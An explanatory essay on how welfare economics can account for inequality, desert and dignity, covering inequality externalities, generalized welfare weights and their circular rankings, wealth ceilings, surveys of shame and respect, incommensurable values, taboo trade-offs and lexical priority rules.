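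Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, notes that economists have drawn opposite lessons from such results. Sen took them as a reason not to insist on the Pareto principle, and Kaplow and Shavell as a reason to leave fairness out. Sen's lesson is convincing in the case of the prude, whose preference is mostly about controlling what someone else reads. It is harder to apply to tenants who want lower rents for themselves, although one might ask why they were never offered a secure lease and a low rent together.

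### Counting inequality as a harm

The Pareto principle doesn't rule out condemning Dan's gain if the gain hurts the other 99 people. Morten Støstad and Frank Cowell therefore propose treating inequality as an externality, a side effect of people's choices that affects others, like smoke from a factory. Støstad's *The power of treating inequality as an externality* uses the example of a stolen bicycle. If inequality increases crime and somebody steals your bicycle, inequality has made you worse off, even if you are neither envious nor altruistic.

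In the version that opens Støstad (2023), *Inequality as an Externality*, a doctoral thesis whose first chapter he wrote with Cowell, a person's wellbeing depends on

x − v(z) − ηθ

where x is what they consume, v(z) is the cost to them of the effort needed to earn z, and θ is inequality in incomes after tax. The number η is how much consumption they would give up to reduce inequality by one unit. Distributional weights can't do the same job, because people decide how much to earn without considering what their income does to everybody else.

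In Dan's case, inequality measured as the mean times the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 49. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of what people have, total wellbeing falls once η exceeds about 0.046. At that value, each of the other 99 people loses the equivalent of 2.3 out of their 50. A utilitarian could then object to Dan's fortune, and so could anyone worried about levelling down, because a fire that destroyed the fortune would help the other 99 people.

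η is difficult to estimate because researchers cannot assign inequality to countries at random, it changes slowly, and crime or distrust may increase inequality as well as result from it. Researchers also have to separate the effects of inequality from those of poverty, and to choose a measure. Relative poverty might matter most for crime, for example, and top incomes for political influence. If the effects are additive, the formula can combine two measures, but each needs its own η.

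Støstad and Cowell mainly use a survey by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues instead of estimating each effect separately. The survey asked people to choose between imaginary societies with different incomes and levels of inequality. The median estimate implies that the average American would pay 13% of their income to live with Denmark's level of inequality. This could still be consistent with the meta-analysis that found practically no link between inequality and satisfaction. If doubling income adds 0.3 points of satisfaction, losing 13% of income lowers satisfaction by only 0.06 points, which surveys could easily miss.

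The estimate has a large effect on taxes. If a government gives no weight to what the very richest consume, their best marginal tax rate τ in this model satisfies

τ/(1 − τ) = η + (1 + η)/b

where b is larger the more top earners reduce their incomes in response to tax. When η is 0, τ is 63%, the rate that raises the most revenue. With the median estimate, it is 81%. The usual argument against such a high rate is that top earners would work less and the government would lose revenue. That still counts against it here, but their working less also reduces inequality, which the first η in the formula counts as a benefit.

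These two tax rates imply that η is about 0.95. In the example with Dan, each of the other 99 people would then lose the equivalent of 47 out of their 50, which is hard to believe. An estimate from comparing societies like the United States and Denmark probably doesn't apply to a society where one person owns half of everything.

The published article, *Inequality as an externality* (Støstad and Cowell, 2024), also finds that American taxes redistribute too little to reflect both a greater concern for the incomes of the poor and a significant concern about the harm inequality does. Yet in surveys of Americans that Støstad ran with Max Lobeck, about 60% said inequality was bad for society as a whole, and 76% said it increased crime. These beliefs show what voters might support, but they are weak evidence of what inequality does.

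Inequality also makes some people worse off simply because they dislike it. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2023) compare four ways of including this in an economic model. In two, people care about how their own position compares with others', and in the other two they care about the Gini coefficient or the lowest consumption in society. The choice can change top tax rates considerably. Harsanyi thought a government should not count such feelings, and it does seem odd to tax Dan more because his neighbours are envious. Støstad and Cowell can leave these feelings out, since a stolen bicycle is a loss to its owner whatever she feels about the rich.

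This approach can include much of the worry about political power, as long as the rich use their power in ways that make others worse off. Rawls's objection goes further, because he thinks citizens are entitled to a fair chance of influence even if the rich govern well. The approach leaves out Nozick's complaint about stolen land entirely, since θ is the same whether Dan's family seized its wealth or earned it.

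The approach also depends on inequality being harmful. If inequality encouraged enough innovation, η would be negative, and Støstad says the best top tax rate could fall below zero, so that the government would subsidise the highest earners. Someone who thinks Dan's fortune is unfair would be unlikely to agree to subsidise it because of such a finding.

### Letting desert set the weights

In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2013, final version 2016), Saez and Stantcheva include fairness directly in how they evaluate tax reforms. They give each person a weight g, the value society places on one more dollar for that person, instead of starting from a social welfare function. They approve a small reform that leaves revenue unchanged if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. The weights can depend on how much tax someone has paid, on their family background,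 or on what they would have done without taxes or benefits.

Suppose that out of 100 people, 70 work, 20 are unable to work, and 10 would work if benefits were less generous. A utilitarian gives the same weight to everyone without a job. Many voters would give no weight to those 10, whom Saez and Stantcheva call "free loaders". That would reduce the average weight of people without jobs by a third, and so lower the best level of benefits.

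Weights can also express the view that it is wrong to tax people differently because of their height, even though tall people earn more on average. Society can give all the weight to whichever group pays the higher rate. A tax on height is then acceptable only if it makes even tall people better off.

The same method could take account of where a fortune came from. If G is the average weight of the highest earners, relative to an average of 1 for the whole population, their best tax rate is

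τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + b)

With the same b as before, the rate is 63% if society thinks the highest earners deserve nothing extra (G = 0), and 46% if it values a dollar for them half as much as for the average person. A voter who thinks most top incomes come from monopoly could therefore defend a higher rate than one who thinks they come from useful inventions, even if both voters agree about how people respond to taxes.

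Sher showed that such weights can make the ranking of tax policies circular. In his example, people in three equally large regions have the same abilities. Someone who pays no tax on extra earnings earns 100, and the effort is as bad for her as losing 50. If she pays a flat tax of 50, she is no better off than if she did nothing (100 − 50 − 50 = 0). A 100% tax on earnings leaves her equally well off, because she stops working and pays nothing. The table shows what people in each region pay under two plans.

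| | East | Interior | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 50 (flat tax) | 0 (100% rate) | 25 (flat tax) |
| Plan B | 0 (100% rate) | 50 (flat tax) | 25 (flat tax) |

Both plans raise the same revenue, and everyone is as well off under one as under the other. If the government moves gradually from A to B, nobody gains or loses along the way, so the two plans must be equally good whatever the weights are.

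Suppose a libertarian gives more weight to people who have paid more tax, and the government considers moving a small sum from each person in the East to each person in the West. Under plan A, easterners have paid more tax than westerners, so the transfer makes things worse. Under plan B, they have paid less, so it makes things better. But everyone is exactly as well off under A as under B, both with and without the transfer, so the two plans must be equally good in either case. These judgements imply that plan A is better than itself, because A is better than A with the transfer, which is as good as B with the transfer, which is better than B, which is as good as A.

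Sher then proved that, in his model, the weights produce a consistent ranking only if each person's weight depends solely on their own wellbeing and on characteristics that taxes can't change. The amount of tax someone has paid fails this test. So does being a "free loader", because whether someone works depends on the benefits available. Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method can be used only to evaluate small changes, not to compare very different tax systems. This is a limited defence, because Sher's circular rankings can appear even among arbitrarily similar tax systems.

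A government could use history consistently by permanently giving half weight to the wellbeing of heirs of people who seized land, then adding up everyone's weighted wellbeing. This would treat two equally poor people differently because of what their grandparents did, which many people would find unfair. As long as the weight isn't negative, another million for a land thief's heir still never counts as making society worse. Saez and Stantcheva require non-negative weights to guarantee that no small reform could make everyone better off than the system their method recommends.

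Sher concludes that anyone who wants to include broader values should reconsider the Pareto principle. He thinks we might reasonably call it an improvement if the tax system became much fairer but everyone became very slightly worse off. He at least states the objection honestly, since he admits that fairness may leave people worse off.

### A ceiling outside the function

An economist could instead treat the objection as a rule about what a government may do. The government would choose whatever produces the most wellbeing, provided that nobody owns more than, say, 1,000. This rule would stop Dan from owning 5,000 without implying that his owning it makes society worse. Nozick called such rules side constraints. The ones he defended protect property, so he would have rejected both a ceiling and the taxes needed to enforce it.

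Adopting a ceiling means giving up the Pareto principle as a guide to policy. Suppose Dan has invented a drug that would make everyone else healthier, but he will produce it only if he can keep 5,000. Everyone would accept this bargain, but the ceiling forbids it, so all 100 people are worse off than they could be. Supporters of ceilings can reply that few inventors would refuse to work for 1,000. That may be true, but then the ceiling does little harm because most inventors would work for less, and it could do much more harm when an investment needs a lot of capital.

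A wealth ceiling can also reduce tax revenue, as Robeyns's critics warn. Suppose raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 1,100 would bring in enough tax to pay for a clinic that saves five lives a year. If a supporter would raise it to save those lives, she is weighing wealth concentration against other things, and the ceiling stands in for a weight she hasn't stated. If she wouldn't, she is putting a limit on wealth ahead of people's lives, which is difficult to defend.

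Ceilings are also little help in comparing countries where people exceed them. If one country has a single person 1,000 over the limit and another has fifty people each 10 over, the first is worse by total excess wealth and the second is worse by number of people. Either choice again gives us a function that penalises large fortunes, so a fire that destroys part of one counts as an improvement.

The best case for a ceiling on wealth may be practical. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, when regulators are unsure of the costs, a fixed limit can work better than a tax if the harm rises steeply beyond a certain point, as when pollution is harmless up to some level and then kills all the fish in a lake. Great wealth might be similar if fortunes do little political harm until they are large enough to buy a newspaper or decide an election. Nobody has shown where that point is, and it probably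 depends on a country's laws.

Governments can also limit what money buys, rather than how much people own, by restricting donations and making leases more secure. The software founders in Birch could then keep their 20 million, so this would preserve more of the benefit that wealth can bring to other people than a ceiling would.

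## Why dignity is hard to put on a scale

Laws against selling votes or children imply that some things have no proper price. Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything in an ideal community of rational beings has "either a price or a dignity". Something has a price if an equivalent could replace it. A carpenter's skill has a market price, and a friend's wit has what Kant called an affective price, because we enjoy it. Keeping a promise out of principle has dignity, and so do human beings as far as they are capable of morality. Kant put dignity "infinitely far above all price" and thought that even comparing the two would violate dignity.

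Kant did not object to paying people for their work. His principle forbids treating someone merely as a means, so you may hire a carpenter to build a shelf, but not trick her into it by promising wages you don't intend to pay.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the English word mostly meant high rank until about 1830 to 1850. It now has several other meanings, and only some of them describe something a survey could record.

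Dignity can mean a moral status that everyone has equally, whatever they do and whatever happens to them. This is probably what Leo XIV means when he calls each person's dignity immeasurable, and it is a reason to value preventing each person's death equally. A prisoner has as much of this status as the guard who beats him. If an economist gave it a value D and added it to a social welfare function, the total for a fixed population of n people would rise by nD under every policy, so the ranking of policies would not change.

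The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the example of slavery to explain how human rights charters can call dignity inherent and also tell governments to establish it. A slave can be free by right and still be in chains, and his right to freedom is the reason to remove them.

People also talk about treating someone with dignity, which means showing them respect. An official can do this one day and fail to the next.

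A third use concerns whether people can appear in public without shame. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that a day labourer in most of Europe would be ashamed to go out without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Sen concluded that people everywhere need to be able to avoid such shame, but that the goods required depend on where they live. *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (Bray, de Laat and colleagues, 2019) reports a modern case from Tanzania, in which a teacher punished pupils for not tucking in their shirts, without realising that the pupils were hiding torn shorts.

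### Asking people about shame and respect

*The Ability to go about Without Shame* (Zavaleta Reyles, 2007) proposed eight indicators that countries could add to their household surveys. The indicators became part of the work of the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre that studies aspects of poverty missing from official data. The table gives some of the questions from a later version (Zavaleta, 2011).

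| Subject | What interviewers ask | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Would you be ashamed if you were poor? | Yes or no |
| Proneness to shame | How common are ten feelings, such as embarrassment or feeling ridiculous? | Four steps, from almost always to rarely or never |
| Respect | To what extent do people treat you with respect? | The same four steps |
| Prejudice | Has anyone treated you with prejudice in the last three months? Who, and why? | The same four steps, then lists of places and reasons |
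| Past humiliation | How seriously has being excluded, ridiculed or put down harmed you during your life? | Four steps, from a lot to very occasionally |

*Shame, Humiliation and Social Isolation* (Mills, Zavaleta and Samuel, 2014) reports results from 1,432 Chilean households interviewed in 2009. About 17% of people said someone had treated them with prejudice in the last three months. The figure was 24% in the poorest fifth and 10% in the richest. Of those affected, 40% thought the reason was their social and economic position, and about a quarter gave no reason or didn't know. People in the poorest fifth most often named health services as the place where it happened (39%), while richer people most often named work.

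A health minister could act on these figures without deciding how much respect is worth in money, but they are weaker evidence of how badly people are treated. Mills and colleagues explain that people who feel shame believe they deserve it, whereas people who feel humiliated usually believe they don't. A patient whom nurses have insulted for years may come to think that someone like her can't expect better, and stop reporting prejudice. The indicator would then improve even though the nurses treat her no better. The gap between rich and poor in Chile could therefore be larger than the survey suggests. It could also be smaller, if poor patients sometimes blame prejudice for delays that everyone suffers.

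Comparing countries is even harder. In a 2012 survey in Chad, close relatives were the main source of prejudiced treatment, so a national rate there would measure something quite different from the Chilean rate.

Bray and colleagues started with people living in poverty rather than with a questionnaire. Between 2016 and 2019, these people worked as researchers alongside academics and practitioners in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, Britain and the United States. Each group first discussed poverty separately, then the groups compared and challenged one another's conclusions. They agreed on nine dimensions of poverty. Three were familiar: lack of decent work, insufficient income, and material deprivation. The other six included "social maltreatment", in which other people judge or treat the poor badly, and "institutional maltreatment", in which public bodies ignore, humiliate or harm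 them. An elderly Tanzanian woman said her neighbours no longer invited her to weddings because they knew she couldn't contribute. In France, practitioners said some people no longer dared to go to the town hall.

The similarity of the lists from such different countries is good evidence that disrespect is a large part of what people find bad about poverty. The lists don't show how common each kind of maltreatment is, because the samples weren't representative.

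Insee, the French statistical office, has tried to find out what it would take to get such figures. Its *Mieux comprendre et mesurer la grande pauvreté* (2026) describes a project with two charities and the Paris School of Economics. A doctoral student first checked the existing French data against the dimensions the French researchers had identified. The data covered material deprivation and physical health well, covered institutional maltreatment only partly, and had no variable for social maltreatment. Twenty-one people with experience of poverty then described what the missing dimensions meant to them. One example was people addressing a poor migrant with the familiar *tu* instead of the polite *vous*.

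Some of them also tested draft survey questions. They found it clearer to ask whether people have a place in society than whether they are well integrated. They suggested that a question about food aid should let people answer that they need it but stay away out of shame. They had trouble with scales from 0 to 10 until somebody compared them to the pain scale used in hospitals. This is worrying because life satisfaction surveys rely on such scales and should be able to show who is worst off.

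The doctoral student's own analysis is more encouraging. Including health and isolation, rather than using income alone, substantially changed who counted as poor. Whether she weighted the dimensions arbitrarily or by people's estimated preferences made much less difference. If that also held for respect, disagreement about its exact weight would be a weak reason to leave it out.

### Whether respect has to be useful

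Experiments can also test whether small changes in how governments and charities offer help affect how people feel about taking it. In *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity* (2020), Catherine Thomas and colleagues gave cash to 565 residents of low-income settlements in Nairobi, along with one of three messages chosen at random. The messages described the money as relief from poverty, a way to pursue personal goals, or a way to help the community advance. Participants then chose between business skills videos and entertainment videos. The personal goals and community messages both made people more confident in their own abilities than the poverty message did, but only the community message reduced feelings of stigma and led significantly more people to choose the business videos.

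American results are mixed. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) sent different notices to about 35,000 Californians who had not claimed a tax credit for low earners. Simpler notices led more people to claim the credit, but wording meant to reduce stigma had no clear effect. Jessica Lasky-Fink and Elizabeth Linos later found that letters with less stigmatising language did increase interest in help with rent.

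These studies show that some aspects of respect are measurable and cheap to improve. But they mostly evaluate respectful wording by its effects, such as more claims or more interest in business skills. If an insulting letter produced just as many claims as a polite one, most people would still think the government should send the polite one. Someone who thinks people are owed respect would not need an experiment to show that it works.

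### Value judgements inside the data

To count how often officials humiliate people, a statistician has to decide what humiliation is, including whether it covers asking a woman claiming benefits who she sleeps with when the law makes her payment depend on the answer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that we can't split words like "cruel" into a neutral description and a separate feeling of disapproval. Without some understanding of why cruelty is bad, we wouldn't know which new cases to call cruel, and the same seems to be true of humiliation.

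Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, calls statements such as "commuting reduces wellbeing" mixed claims. They are empirical, since data could refute them, but one of their terms contains a judgement about what is good for people. She thinks a science of wellbeing without such claims would no longer be about wellbeing, so instead of avoiding them, researchers should state the judgements openly and discuss them with the people affected. The French project did something like this, but charities recruited and accompanied its participants, and poor people who avoid charities might have said other things.

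Value judgements do not make the results arbitrary. Doctors need some idea of what is bad for people before they can call a condition a disease, and they can still count cases accurately. But when two countries disagree about whether an official's question is degrading, a difference between their statistics may reflect that disagreement rather than a difference in how officials behave.

### What happens when respect becomes a target

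The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that the more governments use a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will distort both it and the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was the police, who can reduce recorded crime by classifying offences as less serious. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, arguing that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials try to use them for control.

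Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a year, of whom 200 are homeless. Of the homeless patients, 40% say that staff treated them with respect, compared with 90% of the others, so the clinic's overall score is 80%. If the government pays clinics according to this score, the easiest way to raise it is to turn away homeless patients. If the clinic turns away half of them, its score rises to 84%, and 100 people go without a doctor. A survey of everyone in the area, including those who stay away, would make this harder to hide. Not tying anyone's pay to the result would also help.

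Measuring something can also change what people think it is. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines how organisations turn different qualities into amounts of one thing. Espeland had studied plans for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Yavapai people's reservation. Officials tried to be fair by including the loss of the land in a formal comparison of the options. Many Yavapai objected to the comparison itself, and a higher valuation would not have resolved their objection, because they saw the land as part of who they were and not as something for which they could be fairly compensated.

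### When neither option is better

The Yavapai's objection suggests that some values are incommensurable, meaning we can't measure them on a common scale. Joseph Raz gave a precise test for incommensurability in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

Suppose Ana can work in a care home for 24,000 a year, with a manager who respects her, or in a warehouse for 34,000, where the manager shouts at staff and searches their bags. After thinking hard, she judges neither job better than the other. It might seem that they must then be equally good. But if they were, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better job. Suppose the warehouse now offers 34,100. Ana is glad of the extra 100, yet she still doesn't think the warehouse is better than the care home. In symbols, if v is the value of a job, equality would mean that

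v(warehouse at 34,100) > v(warehouse at 34,000) = v(care home)

and the warehouse job would have to win. Since it doesn't, the two jobs were not equally good. No single number for each job can represent Ana's judgement.

One reply is that Ana doesn't know which job is better, and a week in each might help. But she may already know exactly what both are like and still find no answer. John Broome has defended another reply, that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. There may be no exact salary at which the warehouse job becomes better, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

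Ruth Chang accepts that neither job is better and that they aren't equal, but argues that we can still compare them. If the warehouse paid only 5,000, the care home would clearly be better. If the warehouse's pay then rose by 100 at a time, it is hard to believe that any one step would make the jobs incomparable, so they should still be comparable at 34,000. Chang calls such options "on a par". Critics point out that similar reasoning would prove that a man never goes bald by losing one hair at a time. Even so, Chang seems right that we can often compare very different goods, since almost everyone would say that one rude remark matters less than a year's wages.

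An economist can partly represent Ana's view by using a range instead of a single weight. Suppose respect at work is worth between 8,000 and 12,000 a year to her, and one job counts as better only if it is better at every value in that range. At 34,000, the warehouse pays 10,000 more, so neither job counts as better, and a raise of 100 doesn't change that. Above 36,000, the warehouse job is better. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but that may be all her judgement supports. The method's weakness is its exact boundary, since Ana would hardly say that the warehouse job becomes better at precisely 36,000.

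### Budgets trade these things anyway

Economists often answer that governments have to choose, whatever philosophers think about measuring dignity. If a ministry rejects a training programme for clinic staff that would cost 2 million and spare 1,000 patients humiliating treatment, it appears to value sparing each patient at less than 2,000. A minister's choices between clinics imply a value for a year of life in the same way.

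This argument is strong where respect costs money, as it does when a state hires judges or builds single cells for prisoners. It is weaker as an argument that everything has a price. Raz observed that many married people would take a job that keeps them away from home for a month, but would be indignant if someone offered them money just to leave their spouse for a month. The absence and the pay could be the same in both cases. Raz thought that refusing to exchange companionship for money is part of being a good friend or spouse. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that we value things in different ways, such as using a tool, respecting a colleague or loving a child. She argues that what someone would pay shows at most how much they want something, not whether they value it in the right way.

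A ministry can refuse to sell permission to humiliate patients and still limit what it spends to prevent humiliation, without contradicting itself. The limit shows what the ministry was willing to give up for one programme, not that a company could pay 2,000 per patient to make up for insulting them.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react when someone weighs such things against money. Participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against money. In another version, the administrator had to choose between Johnny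 and another child who also needed a liver, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off.

Participants were angriest when the administrator kept the money instead of saving Johnny. They also thought worse of an administrator who saved Johnny after long thought than of one who saved him at once. When the administrator had to choose between two children, they thought better of him if he took a long time to decide. People who had read about the taboo trade-off were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, as if they needed to clear their conscience.

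Yet $1 million spent on better equipment and doctors might save several other children. Tetlock later found that people object less to such decisions when told that the money will save other lives. Much of the anger therefore seems to come from how an official describes the choice. These reactions show that many people reject comparing a life with money, but not that they would put one life ahead of everything money can do. Officials can exploit this by saying that a cut will save other lives, which may win support even if the savings are eventually spent on something else, such as a car park.

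### What absolute priority would mean

Someone who agrees with Kant that dignity is above all price might conclude that it should always come first. Let D be the share of dealings with officials in which people receive respectful treatment, from 0 to 1, and let M be the country's total income. One state of society is then better than another if D is higher, or if D is the same and M is higher. Mathematicians call this a lexical ordering because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing the second letters only if the first letters are the same.

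The ordering is consistent but very demanding. Raising D from 0.900000 to 0.900001 would justify any loss of income, even one that left most people hungry. The government would have to keep spending on respect as long as more spending could raise D at all. Income would matter only when two policies had exactly the same D, which would hardly ever happen.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent an ordering that ranks states by respect (D) first and uses income (M) only to break ties, if D and M can both vary continuously. Suppose a function u(D, M) did give better states higher numbers. For any D, u(D, 2) is greater than u(D, 1), because more income is better when respect is the same. There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we can pick one between u(D, 1) and u(D, 2). A higher level of respect, D′, is better even with less income,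 so u(D′, 1) is greater than u(D, 2), and the fraction we pick for D′ must be larger than the one for D. Every value of D would therefore have a different fraction. But all the fractions fit in a single endless list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can contain every number in a continuous range, so there are too few fractions for all the values of D and u can't exist.

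Debreu's result matters less in practice than it may seem. If statisticians round D to whole percentages, the score

D + M/(1 + M)

represents the ordering perfectly well, because the part that depends on income always stays below 1 and can never make up for a percentage point of respect. A government could publish this score tomorrow. The real objection is that hardly anyone would want to follow it.

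### Minimum levels and prohibitions

A less extreme rule gives dignity priority only up to a minimum. For example, the government could aim for the highest income as long as officials treat people respectfully in at least 95% of cases. It would then no longer have to give up any amount of income for tiny improvements above that level. But moving from 94.9% to 95% would still outweigh any amount of income, and further improvement, even to 100%, would count for nothing. And if the remaining 5% of cases always involved the same homeless people, the country would meet its target while humiliating them every time. A minimum for each person would be fairer, but it would cost more, and a poor country might not be able to reach it for everyone at once.

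Rights often work differently, by limiting what a government may do to people. Suppose a rebel group will torture five prisoners unless a minister orders the torture of one. If a function subtracts a large penalty for each victim, giving the order scores higher than refusing, and raising the penalty only widens the gap. A minister who believes she must never torture anyone will refuse, even though she doesn't think five victims are better than one. Her reason is about what she may do, which a ranking of states of society leaves out. One could write a function that counts only torture she orders herself, but the rebels' leader would need a different one, and neither would be a ranking for society as a whole.

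Kant's idea of dignity is closer to this kind of rule than to a very large number. In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader argues that we should think of humanity as having a status rather than a value. A status determines how others must treat whoever has it. If dignity were a value, it would be natural to want as much of it as possible, and a government might have a reason to violate one person's dignity to protect more of it elsewhere.

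The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP seems to have had something similar in mind. Its dashboard includes indicators for human rights, but the group adds that torture, forced disappearances and similar crimes "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics". It wants legal commitments, qualitative monitoring and strong institutions to supplement the indicators. Counting victims is still useful. In 1984 an Argentine commission documented nearly 9,000 people who had disappeared under military rule, and prosecutors used its evidence against the generals. But a government that cuts the number of people it tortures from 40 a year to 20 has not half met its obligation, and economic growth does not make up for the 20 it still tortures. Governments that torture also hide it, so a low official figure may only mean that nobody could investigate.

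Absolute prohibitions are also hard to apply when officials can't be sure whether they are breaking them. Most people think a state must not punish the innocent, yet courts sometimes do. Suppose judges convict only when they are at least 95% certain of guilt. Each conviction may then seem acceptable. But if 100 convicted defendants each have an independent 5% chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the prohibition covered this risk, the state would have to close its courts, crimes would go unpunished, and more people would become victims. If it doesn't, someone has to choose how certain judges must be, and a stricter standard protects more innocent defendants but leads to more victims of crime.
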